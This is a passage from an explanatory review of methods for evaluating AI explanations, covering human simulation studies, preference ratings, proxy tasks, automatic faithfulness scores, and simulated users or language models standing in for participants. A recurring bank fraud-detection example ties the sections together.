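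Their counterfactual test was simpler than the one Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Students saw an edited version of an input and predicted whether the output would change, which is easier to score. Researchers still use this format. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for instance, applies it to explanations of language models.

Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted people's income from tabular personal data. Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which gives a rule that usually leads to the same output; Prototype, which shows a similar known case; Decision Boundary, which shows step by step how an input could change until the output flips; and Composite, which combines the other four. The table gives the gains in percentage points. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last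 two combine both models.

| Method | Income data | Film reviews | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 gains, LIME on the income data and Prototype in counterfactual simulation, were statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, since about one in 20 such comparisons would pass the usual test by luck if no method worked. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the other methods may still have helped, but by too little for a study the size of Hase and Bansal's to detect.

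### What can distort the score

An explanation can reveal the model output that participants are asked to predict. LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, so a participant who reads "0.82" can predict that the model will flag a payment without understanding why. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. In their counterfactual test, they explained the original input and asked people about an edited version.

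When the explanation has to accompany the input being tested, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a way to correct for explanations that give away the output. Researchers first check, for each input, whether an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. They calculate the gain in accuracy separately for inputs where this is possible and inputs where it isn't, then average the two gains. Suppose explanations give away the output for 80 of 100 payments. If accuracy rises from 60% to 95% on those 80 and falls from 60% to 50% on the other 20, the adjusted gain is 12.5 percentage points, compared with 26 points across all 100 payments.

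Unadjusted gain: 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × (−10) = 26 points

Adjusted gain: (35 − 10) / 2 = 12.5 points

The adjustment halves the score, but the bank would also want to see the two gains separately, because the explanations that didn't reveal the answer misled people.

Participants may also be able to do the task without the explanation. If the bank's model is right about 90% of payments, someone who is good at spotting fraud can predict about 90% of its outputs without knowing how it works. That leaves little room for an explanation to improve the score. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each kind, so that a participant who always gave the true answer would be right only half the time.

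Memory causes a different problem when the same person does trials with and without an explanation. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants thought aloud while predicting a model's outputs. One had memorised the weights in the explanation and said it made no difference whether they were on the screen. The explanation had taught this participant how the model worked, but comparing the two kinds of trial would show no gain. Others completed counterfactual trials by repeating an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new case.

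The last distortion comes from the instructions, and subtraction can't remove it. In forward simulation, participants have to think about the model because every question is about it, whereas a fraud analyst can decide about a payment without reading the explanation.

### Studies that measure preference

Many studies with people ask for preferences instead of predictions. A careful recent example is *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, by Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026). They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews and learned, for instance, that people distrust long reviews and trust those that mention a product's faults. They then had ChatGPT classify reviews and explain each verdict using such cues. One explanation was that a reviewer had bought the same toy as a Christmas gift for a daughter and a birthday gift for a son. The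 rival explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced an existing fake-review classifier.

Naveed and colleagues recruited 192 people through Prolific and kept the 166 who passed every attention check. In each of six rounds, participants saw a review with both explanations and compared them on a five-point scale, which the researchers scored from −2 (the other explanation is much better) to +2 (the written explanation is much better). On average, participants favoured the written explanation on all six qualities, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for decision support, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for low mental effort.

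These participants almost certainly preferred the written explanations, but the six results are closer to two separate findings. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and trust and decision support had a correlation of 0.96, so people seem to have formed one general impression and repeated it. Only mental effort was clearly distinct. "Decision support" was also a matter of opinion. Participants rated statements such as "The explanation helped me make a better decision", but the researchers didn't measure whether their decisions improved. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the study couldn't show whether a fluent explanation would persuade people to accept a wrong verdict. The instructions to ChatGPT aimed to reproduce the way people reason about reviews, not the way the classifier worked, so a high rating is no evidence that an explanation was faithful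 to the classifier.

The procedure also forced participants to pay attention, because they had to spend at least two minutes on each round. Naveed and colleagues describe the intended users as shoppers who make quick judgements under time pressure. The few participants who saw an advantage in highlighting usually mentioned its speed, which matters more to shoppers in a hurry than to people in the study.

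Earlier evidence gives reason to doubt that ratings can replace measures of performance. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. For film reviews, when a student raised a rating from 4 to 5, the chance of a correct prediction changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there may be no relation between the two. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that ratings may depend on who the participants are and how researchers word the questions.

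### The same explanations in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from a simplified task carry over to the real task. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, whose answers the researchers had prepared, was correct for 18 of the 24 meals.

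Each participant saw 12 meals with one kind of AI explanation and 12 with another. Example-based explanations showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised, from which people could work out the fat content. Both kinds could expose a mistake. In one case, the examples showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In another, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon, but the photograph showed apples and beets.

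Buçinca and colleagues recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk for the proxy task and kept 183. These participants saw the true fat content of a meal and predicted what the AI would answer. For the decision task, they recruited 113 new participants and kept 102, who judged the meal themselves without seeing its true fat content. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw both recommendations and explanations.

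| Measure | Task | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who preferred it | Predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Share who preferred it | Deciding | 37% | 63% |
| Share who trusted it more | Predicting the AI | 58% | 42% |
| Share who trusted it more | Deciding | 35% | 65% |
| Correct answers, all meals | Predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct answers, explanation wrong | Predicting the AI | 40% | 41% |
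| Correct answers, AI right | Deciding | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers, AI wrong | Deciding | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred examples, while people who made the decision preferred rules. The decision-makers' preference also did not match their performance, because they caught more of the AI's mistakes with examples.

Explanations helped the decision-makers. They were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. But they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

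Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by mental effort, which people avoid when they can. In the proxy task, participants had to study the explanations, so they preferred the kind that took less work, and 61% said that the rule-based AI had required more thought. Participants in the decision-making task could answer without studying anything. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that those who saw a list of ingredients accepted the recommendation without checking the list. The list may also have made the AI look more competent.

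A third study gave this account some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in a laboratory while thinking aloud. The researchers expected them to resemble the online decision-makers, but eight preferred examples and ten found them easier to understand, much like the participants in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made people pay attention to them. If so, thinking aloud, a standard way to study how people use a system, changes the behaviour that researchers want to observe.

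But this is weak evidence. If people in general were evenly divided, eight or more in a group of 11 would still prefer examples about one time in nine. Graduate students in a laboratory may also differ from online workers for other reasons. Many of the 11 said examples made errors easier to spot, but they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result.

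### What the comparison can support

The reversal of preferences is unlikely to be chance. The gap between 62% and 37% is large for samples of this size, and Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up. The reversal shows that lay people's preference between the same two kinds of explanation can switch when their task changes. A researcher who finds that people prefer one explanation when predicting a model's output can't assume they will also prefer it when making decisions.

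The evidence about performance is less clear. Overall accuracy did not differ between the two kinds of explanation in either task, so the proxy task correctly predicted that result. The only difference it did not predict was in how well people handled the AI's mistakes. That difference is based on few observations, since each of the 65 participants saw three mistakes with each kind of explanation. The gap between 63% and 48% is about 29 answers out of 195.

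The proxy task also lacked safeguards that Hase and Bansal used. It had no arm without explanations, so we can't tell whether either kind of explanation helped people predict the AI's answers. Participants could also see the true fat content. Since the AI was right about 75% of the meals, participants who always gave the true answer would have beaten the actual average of 64%. A better-designed simulation test might have predicted the decision results better.

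The two groups differed in more than their task. The proxy participants earned $2 and the decision-makers $5, the explanations in the decision task included the AI's recommendation, and only the proxy participants knew the true fat content. Mental effort is a plausible reason for the reversal, but the researchers didn't ask decision-makers how demanding the explanations were.

The results are stronger evidence against relying on preferences than against proxy tasks. The proxy participants preferred examples, which helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but the decision-makers preferred rules, so a designer who followed their preference would have chosen a system whose users accepted more bad advice.

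The study had no expert participants, so it can't show how experts would behave. A dietitian might see at a glance that a list of ingredients is wrong, and so have little reason to skip checking it. A dietitian might also be confident enough to ignore the AI altogether. Buçinca and colleagues class their decision task as application-grounded because the system was for the general public. Under definitions that require experts or a real workplace, both of the studies they compared were simplified, and it remains unknown how well the results of either would hold in a hospital or a bank. These limits are common in this research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people follow AI advice, found that most of the studies used novices and many used simulated AI.

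### When the same people do both tasks

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 lay participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments. In the first, 1,250 people on Mechanical Turk were randomly divided into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, and its formula was either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. For each of 12 apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate. For 11 of the 12 apartments, the predictions were the same in all four groups, so only the presentation differed.

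People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, but on the ten ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and no formula. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions, so if simulation were a good proxy for using a model well, the people who saw the formula should have followed the model most closely.

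The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula, including the amount added per bathroom, gave estimates closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

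The third experiment asked 1,000 people for their own estimates before they met the model, and then let them revise. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, or how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The two-feature formula again made no meaningful difference to how far people followed the model. But people who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already looked closely at the apartment. In the fourth experiment, the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared for participants who saw a note pointing out unusual apartments.

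Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. Buçinca and colleagues give a different account, in which people make poor decisions because they skip the explanation. In the apartment study, participants had to predict the model's output before every decision, so they could hardly ignore the model, and those who saw the formula still did worse on the apartment that mattered most. A simplified task can therefore mislead by making people read an explanation they would skip at work, or by rewarding them for understanding the model when the job requires them to look at the case.

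### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies support some of these findings, although neither repeats the comparison between the two tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after they saw an AI's answer, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI without meaningfully improving average accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw its prediction alone. Both results fit the finding that people's impressions of an explanation poorly predict how well they decide with it. They are less favourable to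 explanations than the food study, where accuracy rose by six points.

There is also some evidence that people skip material when the task allows it. The participants who failed the check hidden in the AI's explanation had all reached the same answer as the AI before they saw it, so they had little reason to read on. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could consult evidence before they accepted or rejected an AI's advice. They agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they reported using the evidence and 64% when they didn't. When they didn't use it, they most often relied on the AI's explanation. However, participants chose when to use the evidence, and those who already doubted the advice may have been more likely to look.

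Studies that use different simplified tasks can also reach different conclusions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of recommendations made to groups of people and measured understanding in three ways: predicting the recommendation, answering counterfactual questions and finding errors. The results differed across the three measures. Counterfactual questions took nearly two minutes each, about twice as long as predictions and three times as long as finding errors, probably because participants had to run through the system's reasoning several times.

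### What simplified studies are good for

Simplified studies remain the best way to isolate a cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could attribute people's mistakes to the formula because nothing else differed between the groups that did and didn't see it. They also chose a case in which the model would be wrong, which a bank can't do in its live queue. Once they suspected information overload, they could test a remedy with a new experiment in the same simple setting.

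The other main defence of simplified studies is that they can reject bad explanations cheaply. Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict a model's decisions "a minimal requirement" because explanations that can't support it under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. *CoAX* (2026) similarly argues that people need to understand an AI's predictions to work well with it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes the same case for automated tests of language-model explanations, where failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for harder ones. It adds that such a test is useful only to the extent that it overlaps with the questions people will really ask.

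The argument is reasonable, but an explanation can fail a simulation test and still be useful. Suppose an attribution shows an analyst that the model flagged a payment because it came from Portugal, and the analyst knows the customer is on holiday there. The analyst can correctly release the payment without being able to predict how the model will treat the next one. Results also depend on the test. In Hase and Bansal's study, the Prototype method did not measurably improve forward simulation but had one of the two significant gains in counterfactual simulation.

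A study must also be large enough to reject an explanation method. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that Composite produced a gain of 3.8 points, with a margin of about 11, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15. Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues decided that a drop in accuracy of less than 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 trials, would be too small to matter, and they then tested whether they could rule out a larger drop. The bank could also set a threshold in advance, test its attribution displays on lay participants, and drop any display whose gain was reliably below the threshold. This would save its analysts' time for the remaining displays.

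## Can automatic scores or simulated users replace people?

Even for a study with lay participants, the bank would have to recruit and pay people. Two cheaper substitutes are a formula that scores the explanation and a program that answers the questions in a participant's place. Either could help the bank choose between explanations if its ranking matched the one from a study with people.

### Scores for counterfactual explanations

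Researchers most often score a counterfactual explanation on sparsity, the number of features it changes, and proximity, the total size of the changes. For an original input *x* and a changed input *x′* with *d* features:

sparsity = number of features *i* for which x<sub>i</sub> ≠ x′<sub>i</sub>

proximity = |x<sub>1</sub> − x′<sub>1</sub>| + |x<sub>2</sub> − x′<sub>2</sub>| + … + |x<sub>d</sub> − x′<sub>d</sub>|

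Lower is better for both. Suppose the bank's model flags a payment of €900 from an unfamiliar device on a six-year-old account. In counterfactual A, the model would have let the payment through if it had come from a familiar device. In counterfactual B, it would have let through a payment of €600 from an eight-year-old account.

The bank has to put euros and years on a common scale before it can add them. It could divide each change by the feature's range (say, €5,000 and 20 years) or by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the feature usually varies (say, €150 and 4 years). Either way, a change of device counts as 1.

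| Score | A: familiar device | B: €600, account two years older |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1 | 2 |
| Proximity, dividing by range | 1 | 300/5,000 + 2/20 = 0.16 |
| Proximity, dividing by standard deviation | 1 | 300/150 + 2/4 = 2.5 |

A is better on sparsity, and B is better on proximity if the bank divides by the range. If it divides by the standard deviation, A is better on both. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) rescales numerical features by their range, while Kenny and colleagues divide by the standard deviation. Two papers can therefore both report "proximity" but rank the same two explanations differently. Neither sparsity nor proximity takes into account that the customer can't make the account two years older.

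### Scores for attributions

The bank's overnight script was a simple deletion test. A fuller version removes features one at a time, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and records the model's output after each removal. The output should fall quickly if the attribution is faithful. The deletion score is the average of the recorded outputs:

deletion = (s<sub>0</sub> + s<sub>1</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub>) / (n + 1)

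Here s<sub>k</sub> is the output after the top *k* features are removed, and a lower average is better. The flagged payment has an output of 0.82, to which the foreign country contributed 0.42, the unfamiliar device 0.35 and the long-held account −0.05. If the model simply adds these contributions, removing the features in that order gives outputs of 0.82, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10, which average 0.34. Another attribution, which ranks the account first, the device second and the country third, scores worse because its outputs of 0.82, 0.87, 0.52 and 0.10 average 0.58.

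The result of a deletion test depends on how a feature is "removed". The bank might replace the country with the customer's home country or a typical value, and an image researcher might paint pixels grey or blur them. Colin and colleagues point out that the test favours attribution methods that themselves use the same replacement. Removal also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is strange. Some researchers retrain the model after each removal to avoid this, but they are then testing a different model. Baer and colleagues add that deletion tests can give different results for different predicted classes and measure a mixture of faithfulness, compactness and completeness.

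Overlap scores compare the highlighted region with a region that ought to matter. The usual formula is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = size of the area in both regions / size of the area in either region

Suppose the relevant part of a curve is 30 points long, and a heatmap highlights a stretch of the same length, shifted by nine points. The two share 21 points, so 70% of the heatmap is in the right place, but the intersection over union (IoU) is 21/39, or 0.54. The pointing game, another common score, checks only whether the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the relevant part, so the same heatmap could get full marks or zero.

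On photographs, the region is usually a box that a person drew around the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains that this can mislead because the network may use different features from the ones people use. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful heatmap highlights the snow and gets a low score for missing the wolf.

Researchers can avoid that problem by planting the region themselves. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a test on reviews with randomly assigned labels. Every article ("a", "an" or "the") was changed to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model learned to classify the reviews with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Many people read attention weights as a sign of which words matter, but the model's weights gave the articles 8.6% of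 the total, barely more than the 7.9% expected by chance from their share of the words. Baer and colleagues caution that in less extreme cases, high accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the planted feature.

Researchers can also test the scores themselves on explanations they know to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this for language models' written explanations in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They edited one version of a model to identify the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another to identify her as a lawyer. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but an explanation that mentions law is unfaithful to the first. A good score should rate the matching explanation higher, which a random score would do half the time. They tested seven published faithfulness scores on four tasks and found that the scores often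 did no better than random.

### Early comparisons with people

Two studies from 2021 compared automatic scores with people's performance. Colin and colleagues calculated deletion scores for the six attribution methods in their image experiments, where participants learned to predict a classifier's output. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people.

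They also looked for other reasons why heatmaps failed. The complexity of a heatmap, which they estimated by how well it compressed as a JPEG file, explained little across the three tasks. The visual similarity of the highlighted parts of the two classes was a better predictor. In the task where no method helped, the classes were kit foxes and red foxes. A heatmap may correctly show that the classifier used a fox's ears, but this doesn't help a person who can't see how the two species' ears differ.

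Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants photographs, each with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap. The correlations between people's accuracy and three overlap scores (IoU, the pointing game and whether IoU exceeded 0.5) ranged from −0.12 to 0.22.

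Both results are weaker than they look. Six methods is a small sample for finding a relation, and the methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of heatmap, so the accuracy measured for a single photograph was very imprecise, which pushes correlations towards zero. The heatmaps also made little difference to accuracy, which left little for a score to predict. On everyday photographs, participants were right 72.4% of the time when shown only the classifier's confidence, and 72.6% and 73.9% with the two attribution methods. They were right 72.1% of the time with a heatmap that highlighted the most eye-catching object and used no information about the classifier.

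### Making heatmaps wrong on purpose

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by making the heatmaps themselves. They asked 200 people to predict how an AI would classify 200-point curves. A peak or valley 30 points long decided the class, but the rest of the curve had random ups and downs of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to know where to look. In one arm the heatmap was in the right place. In the others, the researchers slid it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part that mattered, without changing its colour or smoothness.

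| Heatmap correct | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

For each comparison, the researchers tested whether accuracy had fallen at all and whether the data could rule out a fall as large as their 10-point margin. They called a fall "meaningful" if the first test detected it and the second could not rule out a fall that large.

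| Comparison | Change in percentage points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful fall |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful fall |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful fall |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No meaningful difference |

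The comparison of 85% with 100% failed both tests. Its interval includes both zero and falls of well over 10 points, so there may have been no fall or a large one. The interval is wide because scores varied so much among the 51 participants with correct heatmaps. Of these, 23 predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many others scored close to chance. Nobody whose heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct scored above 75%.

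This is the best evidence so far that faithfulness can matter to people, because the arms differed only in faithfulness. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make no difference. However, accuracy at 70% correctness was close to chance, so it had little room to fall further. Accuracy also fell by about the same amount from 100% to 85% as from 85% to 70%, so a steady decline that ends near chance fits the data as well as a threshold does. For the bank, the unresolved comparison is probably the most relevant, since two competing attribution methods could easily differ by 15 points.

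After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI had used. Only 37 of the 200 named the correct one, the peaks and valleys. Most of the others named something else, such as the overall trend, and 23 people described only the heatmap. Of the 23 who predicted well with correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, and others may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words.

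Participants' sense of their own understanding was unreliable. In the 55% arm, where people did barely better than chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% arm.

The study's tight control makes it convincing but limits what it can show. Every arm had a heatmap, so the study can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. It also tested only sideways shifts, while real attribution methods make other errors too. The bank can't look up its own method in the table either, because it has a deletion score but doesn't know which features drive its model.

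### Counterfactual scores and people's ratings

Liedeker and colleagues made a similar comparison for counterfactual explanations. They trained models to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belongs to, and whether a patient has heart disease. They chose 85 counterfactuals, 30 each for mushrooms and weight and 25 for heart disease. The 167 participants, recruited through Prolific, each rated 12, so about 24 people rated each explanation. They rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The answers were so similar that the researchers also averaged them into a combined rating.

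They compared the ratings with seven automatic scores. Besides sparsity and proximity, these were:

- **Closeness**, the average distance from the changed input to its five nearest neighbours in the training data.
- **Diversity**, how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- **Oracle score**, the probability that the original model gives to the new class, multiplied by the probability from a second model.
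- **Trust score**, the distance from the changed input to known cases of the nearest other class, divided by the distance to known cases of its new class.
- **Completeness**, the share of the importance of the five most important features (as measured by SHAP) that belongs to features the explanation changes.

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the combined rating, at 0.307. The other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. The results for individual datasets conflicted. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with several ratings. For weight categories, diversity, the trust score and completeness had correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

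The direction of these correlations is unclear. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower numbers are better ratings, and a negative correlation with sparsity means people preferred explanations with more changes. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, which is correct only if they reversed the scale first. The paper doesn't mention doing so. Either way, a developer who chose explanations by their diversity score would end up with ones that people like on one dataset and dislike on another.

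Combining the scores didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of prediction model, and on average every kind predicted the ratings of new explanations worse than guessing the mean rating. The best combination for predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations accounted for 33% of the variation, but that figure is partly due to chance, because it is the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations.

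The study could reliably detect only large effects. Each correlation was calculated across the 25 or 30 explanations in a dataset, not the 167 people, which gave an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.5 or more. A true correlation of 0.3 could easily have been missed. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a score so weakly related to people's views would be of little practical use, which is fair if the score is meant to replace people. The study also collected only ratings and gave participants no task to perform. A sparse counterfactual might help an analyst catch fraud even if people find it unsatisfying.

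### Simulated users trained for one task

A formula that scores an explanation does not account for how people will use it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed a substitute that includes the task. They train a machine-learning model, the simulated user, on the information a participant would see and the correct answers to the questions a participant would face. They then test it on new questions and repeat the process for each explanation method. If the simulated user does better with LIME than with SHAP, LIME's explanations contain more information useful for this task.

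They compared simulated users with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, their simulated users did best with LIME, as had the students in Hase and Bansal's study. For each of the other two tasks, they recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk, 20 per arm. In the counterfactual task, participants said whether the model's output would rise if a given feature increased. In the data-fault task, participants saw plots of 1,000 cases and judged whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age before training the model. The table includes GAM, a type of model simple enough to display as one curve per feature.

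| Explanation | Counterfactual: simulated | Counterfactual: people | Data fault: simulated | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 55.6% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated users identified the explanations that helped people in both tasks, which were LIME in the first and SHAP and GAM in the second. A single faithfulness score could not have identified them, because the best explanation changed with the task. Small differences, however, were not meaningful. The simulated counterfactual results are for 16 training examples, close to the 15 that people had. With 1,000 examples, the ranking of SHAP, GAM and no explanation was reversed.

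Chen and colleagues warn against treating a simulated user's accuracy as evidence that an explanation is useful to a person. A simulated user processes every number, doesn't get tired, and has none of the biases that affect people's decisions. For that reason, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of studies with people, concluded that simulations could not yet replace such studies. A simulated user's failure is more informative than its success, because if a program trained on the explanations can't get anything useful from them, a person with a few minutes to look at them probably can't either, provided the researchers chose a program capable of finding the information.

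In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the method on a real job, reviewing online purchases for fraud. Professional fraud analysts had already reviewed purchases with explanations from LIME or one of two other attribution methods, or with only the fraud model's score. None of the explanations had improved on the score alone. Martin and colleagues trained simulated users on 1,000 of the same purchases and tested them on 500. The table shows the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions.

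| What they saw | Simulated users | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score only | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

The simulated users also showed no significant difference between the arms, which Martin and colleagues take as support for the method. This support is weak, because two studies with wide margins of error will often both find no significant difference. LIME came last with both the analysts and the simulated users, but the other three arms came in a different order. Analysts lost least with the score alone, which came third of four with the simulated users.

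For single purchases, the simulated users predicted an analyst's decision no better than the fraud model's score did. Martin and colleagues suggest that analysts use outside knowledge and lack the time to study all 112 features of a purchase.

### Language models as participants

A trained simulated user needs hundreds of examples with known answers, and it can't be asked whether it would follow a piece of advice. A language model can be given the same instructions as people and answer the same questions. Kenny and colleagues tested whether 14 language models that also accept images could reproduce the results of five studies with people, one for each purpose in their "purpose-grounded" scheme.

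The scheme defines a measure for each purpose as the average of an outcome over the people who use the explanation. When the purpose is to recommend an action, for example:

value of an explanation = average of (1 if the person follows the advice, 0 if not) × (benefit of following it)

If one person in ten follows a plan worth €1,000, recommending it yields an average of €100 per person. If half follow a plan worth €300, the average is €150, so the second plan is the better recommendation.

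Kenny and colleagues don't expect a language model to get the same scores as people, only to put the explanations in the same order. They work out when this will happen. Let μ<sub>i</sub> be people's average result with explanation *i*, and let ε<sub>i</sub> be the language model's error, meaning its own average minus μ<sub>i</sub>. The model ranks explanations *i* and *j* correctly if

|ε<sub>i</sub> − ε<sub>j</sub>| < |μ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>|

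Suppose people answer 70% of questions correctly with an attribution and 60% with a counterfactual. A language model that scores 95% and 88% overestimates human accuracy by 25 and 28 points. It still ranks the attribution first, because its errors differ by only 3 points, less than the 10-point gap between the explanations. A model that scores 90% and 93% is off by 20 and 33 points, a difference of 13, and ranks the counterfactual first. A constant bias therefore doesn't change the order, but researchers can't check the condition without μ<sub>i</sub> and μ<sub>j</sub>, the human results that the model is supposed to replace.

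The researchers adapted each human study into written prompts, with images where needed, and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They also resampled each model's answers 10,000 times to see how stable the correlation was.

| Purpose | What the language models did | Conditions | Average correlation | Models whose 95% interval was above zero |
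|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping people engaged | Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 | 13 of 14 |
| Teaching | Learned an invented rule and applied it | 3 | 0.71 | 11 of 14 |
| Judging when to rely on AI | Predicted whether people earn over $50,000 | 3 | 0.67 | 8 of 14 |
| Improving a model | Chose training data for a diabetes model | 3 | 0.57 | 5 of 14 |
| Recommending actions | Rated plans for getting a loan approved | 200 plans | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

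The average correlation over all five was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best with 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst with 0.31. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. Claude 4.8 Opus, for instance, matched people's ranking exactly for teaching and reliance but had a correlation of −0.50 for improving a model.

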